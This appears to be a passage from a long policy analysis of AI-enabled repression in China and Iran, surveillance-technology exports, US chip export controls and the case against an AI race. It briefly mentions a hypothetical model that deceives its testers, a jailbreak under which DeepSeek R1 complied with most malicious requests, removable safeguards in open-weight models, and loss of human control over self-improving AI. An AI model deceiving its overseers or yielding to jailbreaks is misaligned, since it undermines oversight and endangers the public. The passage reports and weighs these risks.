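W is how much the weather favoured unrest, and A is how much AI the police had bought by the previous quarter. W, A and unrest are all measured in standard deviations from the average. Where police had an average amount of AI (A = 0), a one-point rise in W raised unrest by 0.92. Where they had one standard deviation more (A = 1), the same rise in W raised unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or a quarter less. In places that had bought both AI and many cameras, the reduction was half or more. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

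AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies did not have this effect, so the result is less likely to merely reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The simplest version falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, but the estimate meets that standard when the economists allow for differences in population.

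Their figures on police hiring come closest to testing Amodei's premise about enforcers. A year after buying face recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that the technology saves labour, but it is weak evidence on whether a government could manage without loyal officers altogether, because people still analysed the output and made the arrests.

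*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented by a separate group of researchers at a conference in August 2026, has since reported similar results. The researchers used 8.2 million street-view images to map surveillance cameras in China and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone discouraged protest within about 200 metres but did not lower a city's total, possibly because some protesters moved a street or two away. The researchers suggest that face recognition works by letting police find organisers before a protest grows. Their abstract reports an association, and cities that buy a lot of face recognition may differ in other ways. But if cities buy it because they have many protests, that would tend to link face recognition with more protests, which makes the finding harder to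 dismiss.

Neither study shows that AI keeps the Communist Party in power. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI, at least so far. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it mostly describes ordinary Chinese policing. Face recognition can only identify who was in a street. Models that understand conversations might help the police much more, but the studies' data end too early to show whether they do.

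Repression also seems to have helped the Chinese AI industry. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and some were for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. The economists think this was partly because the contracts gave the companies valuable data, such as footage from street cameras.

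### Who buys surveillance AI from China?

The fear of repression extends to governments that buy Chinese technology. Schneier (2025), in *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, quotes a summary of the report *The Party's AI* that calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. China leads by number of deals, but only by a small margin. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international sales between 2008 and 2021, of which China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215.

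The two countries' customers differ more than their totals. Among the world's 100 largest economies, the average country made this many deals over the whole period:

| Buyer | With Chinese sellers | With American sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Autocracies tend to be poorer and buy less advanced technology of any kind, so the economists compared surveillance AI with other high-tech goods, such as robots and genomic products. Relative to those goods, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China. There was practically no such difference in purchases from the United States.

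These governments also bought more when they faced unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year. The economists found no such pattern in mature democracies or in purchases from American companies.

The effect of the purchases on the buyers' politics is less clear. Election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. But Beraja and colleagues found a similar, though less certain, decline among those that bought from American companies. They think governments that want more control tend to both buy surveillance technology and weaken elections, so the technology may not have caused the decline.

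They also found that of the 21 countries that imported the most during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 11% of the time.

The export data support the fear that China's technology reaches governments likely to misuse it, but give less support to the idea that American technology is safe from the same misuse.

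### Power over other states

The military argument starts from how much an advanced AI system could do. Amodei often describes such a system as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model more capable than the best human experts. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines 100 million of these copies, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

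In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued in January 2025 that access to chips could determine which countries have the most advanced AI. He expected AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips to build. If China could get the chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. China might then pull ahead, because its government could direct more talent and money into military uses and it already has a huge industrial base. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while.

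A temporary lead in AI could become lasting if AI speeds up the development of better AI. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued when opening its January hearing that the further ahead a country gets, the faster it can extend its lead (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026).

Several speakers at the hearing were reacting to the Trump administration's decision, a day earlier, to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Pottinger, who leads work on China at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, opened by asking members to imagine that they were considering an arms sale to China. FDD published his testimony as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*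 quotes his warning that the chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", from nuclear weapons to cyber operations. Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that he also called China's inability to make chips at scale the "crucial bottleneck" that keeps the United States ahead.

Oren Cass, the chief economist of American Compass, told the committee that denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security. He was quoting the Trump administration, which had accepted the argument in principle but approved the sales anyway.

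In the best-known version of his argument, Amodei compares chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He was responding to supporters of the sales, who often say that America wins when the world runs on American technology. His comparison assumes that the military use of chips matters more than all their other uses. A year earlier, he had written that the aim was to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But the same chips can be used to design drugs or drones, so a ban on selling them affects both.

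There is some evidence that China's army wants advanced AI. Anthropic's paper reports that Chinese strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American military and eventually overtake it. The paper also says the army already buys commercial Chinese AI, including models from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for cyberattacks.

This shows demand for AI, but it doesn't show that a better model would decide a war. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. That may be realistic for hacking, which needs only software, but it is less plausible for drones or missiles, which armed forces have to build, test and train people to use. The paper gives no example of a weapon introduced that quickly.

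Nuclear weapons also complicate this case, since a country that could retaliate with them might be safe from conquest however good its enemy's AI was. Amodei replies that AI might find hidden submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He says it might also undermine a country through surveillance and propaganda without giving it a clear moment to retaliate. He is not certain that any of this is possible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

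The value of export controls therefore depends largely on when the decisive AI systems arrive. Amodei believes China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that these systems will probably arrive within those years. In that case, even a delay could be enormously valuable. If the systems take twenty years, China may have its own chips by then and the controls will have achieved much less.

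### What if China had built Claude Mythos Preview first?

Anthropic can offer a concrete example of one military use, cyberattack. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws on its own and combine several of them into an attack. Mozilla used it to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times that year's monthly average.

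Suppose an AI model finds an unknown flaw in a program that banks and power companies use. If an American company has the model first, it can warn the program's maker, who writes a fix. Once customers install the fix, hackers can't use the flaw against them, even if a Chinese model finds it six months later. If a Chinese company has the model first, its government could learn of the flaw before anyone in the United States did. Chinese hackers could then get into a power company's network and stay there even after American models found the same flaw.

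The Firefox figures support the first half of this story. The model could find many real flaws and the defenders could repair them quickly, although a count of bugs does not show how many were serious. The second half is conjecture about what the Chinese government would have done, but it is plausible because governments already use unknown flaws for espionage.

The example also shows how a short lead could matter. A few months may be enough to protect a browser that updates itself. Old equipment in a power station can go for years without an update, so a lead helps there only if someone uses the time to update it. The lead also looks threatening from the other side. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the opponent sets up an automatic Gatling gun.

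### A lead as time for safety

The safety argument would apply even if China's government had no bad intentions. Suppose a company discovers that its newest model sometimes deceives the people testing it, and fixing this will take six months. If its nearest rival is 18 months behind, the company can stop, fix the model and still be a year ahead. If the rival is three months behind, the same pause puts the company three months behind, so it will be tempted to release the model without fixing it. Governments face a similar temptation when they consider safety laws.

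Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Anthropic adds that a large American lead would make China more likely to cooperate on the risks.

The argument is stronger if the rival is also less careful, and Anthropic gives several figures to suggest that Chinese developers are:

- In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies published any results of safety evaluations. None published results on whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
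- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models used for comparison.
- An independent assessment from April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than the leading American models.

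The difference between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by chance or small details of the test. The testing centre may be biased, though, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. A company may also run evaluations without publishing them, so the figure of 3 in 13 is a better measure of openness than of caution.

Weak safeguards matter more when a company publishes its model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, because anyone who downloads the model can remove any safeguards it has. For the same reason, though, a high refusal rate would offer little protection in an open-weight model. Anthropic also reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private, which would reduce this danger.

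These figures measure how models respond to harmful requests. They don't show whether a company would delay a dangerous model, or whether American companies would do so if they had more time. The safety argument is weakest on that last point. In Anthropic's own favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, which would be surprising if companies were using much of it to proceed more cautiously.

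A larger lead gives companies the chance to be careful but not much reason to be, so legal requirements could help. In the June essay, Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. This fits polling in which most American voters wanted stricter rules at home as well as limits on China.

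### Amodei's ranking of threats

Amodei does not think authoritarian states are the only ones that might misuse AI. The January 2026 essay ranks four groups by how much they worry its author:

1. **The Chinese Communist Party**, because China combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and an existing system of high-tech surveillance.
2. **Democracies with advanced AI**, because tools that need very few operators could get around the safeguards that stop armies and spies from turning on their own citizens.
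3. **Other undemocratic countries with large data centres**, because their governments could seize the computers and run powerful models on them.
4. **AI companies**, because they control the models and could use them to influence millions of customers. Amodei admits that this is awkward for a chief executive to say.

A country's place in the ranking depends on its AI capability as well as on how repressive its government is. Amodei considers North Korea more repressive than most other countries but less of an AI threat than China, because it has no significant AI industry. He is less worried about the countries in the third group than about China because they can run advanced models but not develop better ones.

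Democracies come second, after China, for much the same reason. If the danger is a government that no longer needs willing soldiers and police, elections alone are not enough protection, because an elected leader could also use AI in their place to stay in power. Amodei would therefore forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people, but let them use it for defence and to weaken autocracies from within.

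Amodei's June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Access to chips would therefore depend on how a government uses AI as well as how it came to power.

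## What is feared from religiously governed states such as Iran?

Religiously governed states raise two fears beyond those about authoritarian states in general. One is that they will use AI to police belief and private conduct as well as political opposition. Iran provides plenty of evidence for this, although most of the technology it uses is quite simple. The other is that rulers who think they serve God will be harder to deter from using AI as a weapon. This fear adapts an old argument about nuclear weapons, and there is hardly any evidence about AI to test it.

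Iranian security forces crushed nationwide protests in January 2026, killing thousands of people, or more than 30,000 by some estimates. On 28 February the United States and Israel began airstrikes that killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him and has stayed out of public view, according to Reuters' *Iran's supreme leader urges Guards-linked Basij volunteers to broaden social reach*. A ceasefire paused the war in April.

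### How Iran polices the hijab

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. Many stopped after Mahsa Amini died in custody in September 2022. The morality police had arrested her over her headscarf. Protests spread across the country, and the UN Human Rights Council set up a mission to investigate the crackdown. The mission's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes how the authorities have since come to rely on technology to enforce the dress code.

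The best-documented tool is a mobile app, Nazer. Suppose a woman drives past without a headscarf:

1. A police officer, or a private citizen whom the state has vetted, enters the car's number plate in the app with the place, date and time.
2. The app flags the car to the police.
3. The car's registered owner immediately gets a text message, which warns that the police will impound the car if she ignores it.

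An update in September 2024 extended the app to women in taxis, ambulances and public transport.

None of these steps needs AI. A person decides that the woman has broken the rule, and the vehicle register supplies the owner's name. The mission also reports the use of drones to look for uncovered women in Tehran and the south in April 2024. It is less sure about face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university, which it says was "reportedly" installed that month. Iran has never let the investigators into the country, but they obtained a copy of the Nazer app, so the evidence for it is strong.

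The warnings continued in 2025. *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026), a UN report on Iran, describes a text from May in which police told a woman that she had appeared in public without a hijab for the fifth time, and gave her 48 hours to arrange for them to impound her car for two weeks. Iranian media reported that some messages went to women's male relatives, and that some women got warnings when they had not left home.

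A stricter "Hijab and Chastity" law would allow up to ten years in prison and expand surveillance, but the Supreme National Security Council suspended it in December 2024, and the mission found it still unimplemented in early 2026. Meanwhile, the authorities punish women under older laws.

### Can the cameras recognise faces?

A full face recognition system was still technically out of reach in December 2025, according to *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025), a report from Holistic Resilience's PRISM project on privacy and surveillance. The report describes scattered trials in places such as metro stations and shopping centres, but no national network. Even a camera that recognises a woman's face cannot easily judge whether her clothing breaks the law, so a person usually has to.

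The authorities get around this by identifying what people carry or drive. A number plate identifies a car's owner, and a state database links a phone's SIM card to a national identity number. In Isfahan, agencies have reportedly used devices that imitate a phone mast to collect the identity numbers of nearby SIM cards. Holistic Resilience found that hijab enforcement in four large cities in 2025 relied on such records rather than face scans. Its report is less reliable on the law, because it treats the suspended hijab law as being in force.

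Leaked contracts have since shown that Iran had more face recognition than this account suggests. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Forbidden Stories, revealed that an Iranian company secretly acquired the rights to FindFace, a Russian program, in 2019. A 2020 contract, priced at about €80,000, promised to identify 100 million faces, more than Iran's population, by searching recorded images in under three seconds. A 2021 contract covered live recognition on 200 cameras.

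Both accounts can be right. Two hundred cameras are too few for a national system, and in April 2025 Tehran's traffic authority announced plans for 15,000 more in that city alone. But the police can catch protesters without live recognition by filming a crowd, searching the recording later and making arrests once the streets are quiet.

It is uncertain whether they did this after the January protests. Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher who examined the leaked documents, told Forbidden Stories that FindFace was probably in use, but called this an assumption. Recorded Future also judges, in *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), that AI surveillance "likely" helped the crackdown. The company sells threat intelligence, so it has some interest in finding threats.

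Surveillance can also work by frightening people. *Iranians told to post pro-government content to regain internet access* (Heidarkhani, 2026) describes unsigned notices warning recipients that "smart surveillance and artificial intelligence systems" were monitoring them. Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations* reports that experts are unsure what the police can do with face recognition, but think the authorities use it to scare people into compliance. Officials therefore have a reason to exaggerate what the technology can do, and their opponents may repeat the exaggerated claims as warnings.

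### Equipment from China

Iran buys much of its surveillance equipment from China. The British human rights group Article 19 examined this trade in *Tightening the Net*, published in February 2026. *Autocrats Are Collaborating on Next-Generation Internet Controls*, by the report's lead author, Michael Caster, describes a $130 million contract that the Chinese company ZTE signed with Iran's main telephone company in 2010 for a nationwide system that could inspect the content of internet traffic. RFE/RL's *Chinese Tech Offers Blueprint For Iran's Digital Crackdown, New Report Says* cites Article 19 as saying that Iran now uses surveillance technologies that China first used against Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

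The evidence of a direct Chinese role in the January crackdown is weaker. The Algemeiner's *China Played Key Role in Iran’s Digital Crackdown on Protesters, Report Shows* (2026) claims more in its headline than Caster does. Caster writes that China's direct role in that month's internet shutdown is unknown, and that a Russian system most likely caused the outages on Starlink, a satellite internet service. When RFE/RL asked whether Chinese experts had helped build Iran's state-controlled internet, Caster said there was "no smoking gun, per se".

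Firmer evidence of Chinese supplies came in May, when Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of the council that oversees Iran's internet, said Chinese hardware for permanently restricting access to the global internet was already in the country, RFE/RL reported. Two weeks earlier, a deputy communications minister had called China's model "in no way feasible" for Iran, because it depends on a domestic market of more than a billion people. A Chamber of Commerce official put the direct cost of the wartime shutdown at up to $40 million a day.

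### What officials have announced since the war

In October 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei called for the police to make "purposeful use of artificial intelligence in data analysis", according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. His call makes clear what the leadership wants, but it isn't evidence of what the police can already do.

A more concrete step followed on 23 November, when the authorities launched an AI platform for neighbourhoods. Mosques run it together with the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Revolutionary Guards. Its official purpose is welfare, and it is meant to list doctors, teachers, clerics and other influential residents and to organise information about families' needs, according to HeadTopics' *Iran : Le Bassidj et l'IA au service de la surveillance de quartier*. President Masoud Pezeshkian wants to extend this arrangement across the country, which has about 80,000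 mosques.

Critics expect the platform to become an intelligence network. *Iran's new AI surveillance network raises fears of crackdown* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports warnings that the platform could help the authorities monitor residents and find government opponents. This is a reasonable inference because the Basij also enforces social codes and suppresses protests. Its commander, the cleric Hossein Taeb, called for a "popular intelligence network" the day before officials announced the platform. Six days after the launch, he signed an intelligence cooperation agreement with the police chief, according to *The role of Basij in suppressing popular discontent in Iran* (Al-Mustafa).

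Much of this coverage comes from the government's opponents. Vilches Arguello writes for The Algemeiner, a pro-Israel newspaper, HeadTopics relies partly on an exiled opposition group, and Al-Mustafa's column appeared in the Saudi press. None reports an arrest resulting from the platform, though it is only two weeks old. Mosques had a role in neighbourhood policing long before the platform. Alfoneh, in *Iran*, notes that some mosques became local Basij headquarters even after the government merged its revolutionary committees into the police in 1991. AI could make such a network's files much easier to search.

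### Military uses and national goals

Iran's official strategy is to become one of the world's ten leading AI powers by 2032, with AI contributing 12% of its economy. Both goals look out of reach for a country under sanctions whose government spent months of 2026 blocking the internet. In March 2025 officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform, built on open-source technology so that it could keep working under sanctions. CISTC's *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway*, an Iranian government account, gave March 2026 as the date for the final version, but by then the country was at war.

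The Revolutionary Guards said during exercises in 2025 that they were using AI in drones and in missiles that could lock on to moving targets. Taeb says AI has made Iran's targeting more precise. Recorded Future says nobody has independently confirmed that Iran used AI on the battlefield, and concludes that AI mostly sped up what Iran was already doing.

Iran's propaganda benefited most clearly from AI. Iranian diplomatic accounts that posted AI-generated memes drew nearly a billion views in 50 days, although view counts do not measure persuasion. Iranian hackers used American chatbots to write code and deceptive messages. In one campaign against Iranian activists, hackers hid malicious code in spreadsheets that supposedly listed dead protesters. The security firm HarfangLab judged that AI had helped them work quickly but had not made up for their limited technical understanding.

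### What religious rule adds

Religious law can make ordinary behaviour an offence, so Iran's government looks for women without headscarves as well as the political opponents a secular dictator would mainly look for. The UN fact-finding mission cites a human rights group's report that a Tehran university expelled ten students over critical posts, breaches of the hijab rules and failure to fast during Ramadan. The authorities have also confiscated property from Bahá'ís, a religious minority, because of their faith, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026). AI that could read private messages might let such a government search for forbidden beliefs as well as breaches of the dress code.

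Religion can also supply enforcers. Amodei fears that AI will let rulers rule without willing police, but Iran is using technology to involve more people. The Nazer app relies on vetted citizens, and in October 2025 a Tehran official announced plans to mobilise 80,000 trained volunteers to enforce the hijab rules. Technology makes their work easier because a text message avoids the street confrontations that discredited the morality police after Amini's death.

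Holistic Resilience argues that hijab enforcement gave the state a reason to build tools that it can also use against protesters and minorities. If so, these tools also threaten people who follow the dress code. Secular governments can also police belief. China's atheist government has punished Uyghurs for ordinary religious practice.

### Are religious rulers harder to deter?

Deterrence works by threatening rulers with the loss of something they value. The historian Bernard Lewis argued in 2006 that the threat of nuclear retaliation might not restrain Iranian leaders with apocalyptic beliefs. By contrast, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 2012 that Iran's rulers wanted to survive as much as other rulers do.

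Iran's record mostly supports Waltz. Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, accepted a ceasefire with Iraq in 1988 after years of insisting on victory. Religious rules have also given way to security. The national security council suspended the new hijab law, and Reuters reports that state media have highlighted women without full hijab at pro-government rallies. In Iran International's *Iran cleric says hijab should not divide wartime mobilization* (2026), a senior ayatollah calls the hijab a religious duty but a secondary issue when the country is in danger.

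These examples cannot rule out that a religious leader would one day accept destruction for the sake of a belief, but a secular dictator about to lose power might take the same risk.

The argument also applies less well to AI than to nuclear weapons. Governments already use AI for hacking and propaganda, which are often hard to trace, so threats of retaliation may do little to deter any government. Recorded Future expects AI to make it even harder to prove that Iran was behind an attack.

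### Creed or capability?

Many people would reply that a government's religion matters less than what it can do and whether anyone can hold it to account. The Taliban in Afghanistan enforce religious rules even more harshly than Iran does. They bar girls from secondary school and require women to cover their faces in public, and they rely largely on human inspectors. If religion were the main danger, Afghanistan would rank above China in warnings about advanced AI, but it hardly features in them because it has no significant AI industry.

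The UN mission attributes Iranian repression to a legal and security system that silences dissent and shields officials from punishment, which a secular state could also have. A secular, elected government does not guarantee that AI is used safely either. The National cites a Bloomberg report that overreliance on AI tools, together with outdated intelligence, contributed to an American strike on a school in southern Iran that killed more than 150 people. The Pentagon has not published its full findings.

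Some analysts put more weight on ideology. Tzvi Kahn argues in FDD's *Iran Utilizing Surveillance Technology to Support Hijab Enforcement* (2025) that Iran enforces the hijab because the government sees women's rights as a threat to its Islamist ideology. FDD favours a hard line on Iran, but his explanation of why the state watches women so closely is plausible. That does not mean Iran would be more dangerous abroad than a secular dictatorship with the same technology.

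In debates about AI, "religiously governed" nearly always means Muslim, so criticism of a government can easily turn into treating Muslims as a threat. Many of the people Iran represses are Muslims themselves, including women who reject the compulsory hijab and Sunni protesters in a state run by Shia clerics. Some Muslim-majority countries let women choose whether to wear a headscarf. Critics can avoid treating Muslims as a threat by naming the institution or practice they object to, such as the Basij or the Nazer app. American chip policy is not based on religion either, since Saudi Arabia can buy chips that Iran cannot.

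### Why chip controls matter less for Iran

The United States has banned most trade with Iran since 1995, with exceptions such as food and medicine. The chip restrictions that began in 2022 were a major change for China, but they added little to the existing embargo on Iran.

Iran's other suppliers are harder to stop. Many of the Chinese companies that make its surveillance equipment are under American or European sanctions, but Holistic Resilience reports that Iran still imports their products through intermediaries. The FindFace contracts also involved shell companies. Biometric Update cites a European Parliament report that names the United Arab Emirates as the largest exporter of components for Iran's surveillance systems. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without a supplier.

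Most of the surveillance described here also needs little computing power. The chip embargo probably does hold back larger projects, such as training a frontier model or analysing millions of conversations and video streams at once. But a police force could run an open-weight model on a few smuggled servers, and some Iranian operatives have used American services. Vilches Arguello reports Anthropic's finding that these operatives used Claude to profile hundreds of Israelis and members of the Jewish diaspora. For Iran, controls on cameras, telecoms equipment and access to models may therefore matter more than tightening the chip rules further.

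## What is the case against singling out states?

Opponents of the restrictions often disagree with one another. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants to sell chips to China so that the United States wins the AI race. Several academics think the idea of a race is itself the danger. Others say that American companies profit from fear of China, or that democracies misuse AI too. The warning about a race is the hardest objection to answer, although it is a stronger argument against rushing AI development than against chip controls. The claim that sales would keep China dependent on American technology is weaker, mainly because the Chinese government has itself been limiting purchases.

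### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

A Chinese company that writes its software for Nvidia's chips has reason to buy the next generation from Nvidia too. If Washington bans the sale, the company buys from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and its money helps pay for Huawei's next design. Huang told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market" from which to expand abroad, according to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*. He also said in his prepared statement, which appears in The Business Times' *‘I take full responsibility’*, that Washington has more say over who gets the most advanced technology when American products set the world standard.

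David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sacks has also warned that the United States will not be the world's leading country if it loses the AI race. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, finds these positions hard to reconcile.

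They are compatible if winning means market share. Some of Trump's advisers have doubted that AI as capable as people is close. If it isn't, letting China have more computing power for a few years does little harm. That assumption looks weaker now. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis from December 2026, concludes that AI able to build its own successors without human help is not yet possible but may be near.

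Huang has an obvious interest in the outcome. He has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, skipped a meeting with Huang in December 2025 and told reporters that Huang was not "an objective, credible source" on the subject. Huang does accept some limits. According to the December statement, national security must set the boundaries and American buyers should get the best chips first.

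The main reply is that a country can become dependent only if it cooperates. Amodei wrote in January that nobody can get China "addicted" to American chips, because it will build its own industry whatever happens and sales only help it in the meantime. Events since then mostly support this. The US government granted licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, but Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government had restricted some of the sales. Chinese companies wanted the chips and reportedly ordered more than 2 million for 2026, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). They might well have become dependent on the chips if their government had not intervened.

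Huang has also said that China has "all the chips they need", in a Fox Business interview, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If so, American chips would give Washington little leverage over China. Other estimates suggest that China is still very short of chips. Hudson Institute, an American think tank that wants to preserve the US lead in computing power, cites a forecast that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1% to 2% of the about 6.9 million forecast for the United States.

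The gap could still close over several years. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use, under two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chipmaking:

| American policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let China buy chips and rent computing power from American firms | 5 times | 3 times |
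| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave a larger American lead in both columns. But Huang claims that this strictness speeds up Chinese chipmaking. If a strict policy leads to fast growth and a looser one to slow growth, the American lead is about fivefold under either policy, so the controls have gained nothing by 2030 and Nvidia has lost sales. These are one consultancy's forecasts, but they show that the benefit of strict controls depends heavily on the size of that effect, which Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* treats as a matter of legitimate debate.

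### Does repression at home mean danger abroad?

Critics argue that a country deciding whom to deny chips should consider which states are aggressive, and that autocracy is a poor substitute for that test. A government can jail its opponents and leave its neighbours alone. Amodei accepts that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression, and China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. An elected government can also invade another country, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

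American law mixes concerns about repression and military danger. The arms embargo that puts China in Country Group D:5 began after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and it is now part of the basis for export controls that officials justify by military danger.

What particular authoritarian states have done abroad is evidence about those states, and it doesn't show that autocracy was the cause. Supporters of the controls can point to a 2025 speech in Paris, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), in which Vice President JD Vance said that some authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces, capture foreign data and spread propaganda in other countries. Political scientists have long observed that established democracies hardly ever fight each other, but democracies fight other kinds of states fairly often.

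A test based only on conduct would probably change the official reasons for the controls more than the list of targets. Russia would fail it because it invaded Ukraine, and China might fail it because it threatens to take Taiwan by force. Regime type also matters for predicting behaviour over decades. A ruler who faces no election, court or free press can change course quickly, and outsiders may have little warning.

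Singling out states can also be defended without appealing to a foreign threat. A country may refuse to supply tools of repression because it does not want to take part in repression. That is a good reason to withhold face recognition from a police force, but a less obvious reason to withhold general-purpose chips, which hospitals and universities also use.

### The dangers of a race

American politicians often describe AI as a contest that one country will win. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, said at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

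The fullest argument against acting on this belief comes from Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as people, may arrive within decades or sooner. Superintelligence, far beyond human ability, could follow quickly.
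2. Some people believe that the first country to get there could dominate the rest. The belief is enough to start a race even if it is wrong, because neither the United States nor China would want to risk coming second.
3. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States.
4. A race makes war more likely, possibly nuclear war.
5. A race also leaves less time and money for making sure that people can control the systems they build.
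6. If people lose control, the country that came first loses as well. Both countries therefore have a vital interest in avoiding a race.

The fourth step rests on several mechanisms. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side might think it was stronger and expect to win a war. A government that feared its rival was about to pull decisively ahead might attack first. One that was falling behind might let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent for this.

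Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless computing. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

Chip controls could add to the danger. Rhodium Group warns that if the controls corner China, it will look for leverage over the United States, perhaps around Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

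The fifth step starts from the claim that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A company under pressure has a reason to skip tests, secrecy keeps outsiders from checking its work, and rival countries stop sharing safety research. With many developers, the least careful one can decide the outcome for everybody. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The worry is therefore common among researchers, though nobody has a track record of predicting such events.

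Rendall and colleagues directly challenge Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. They argue that his plan depends on China not starting a war while the United States approaches superintelligence. China must then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation with losses the United States can bear. The plan also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

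Supporters of the controls can answer that restricting a rival is different from racing against it. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies reason that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. Chip controls can slow China without its consent. On this view, a country that used them while holding back its own companies would not be racing.

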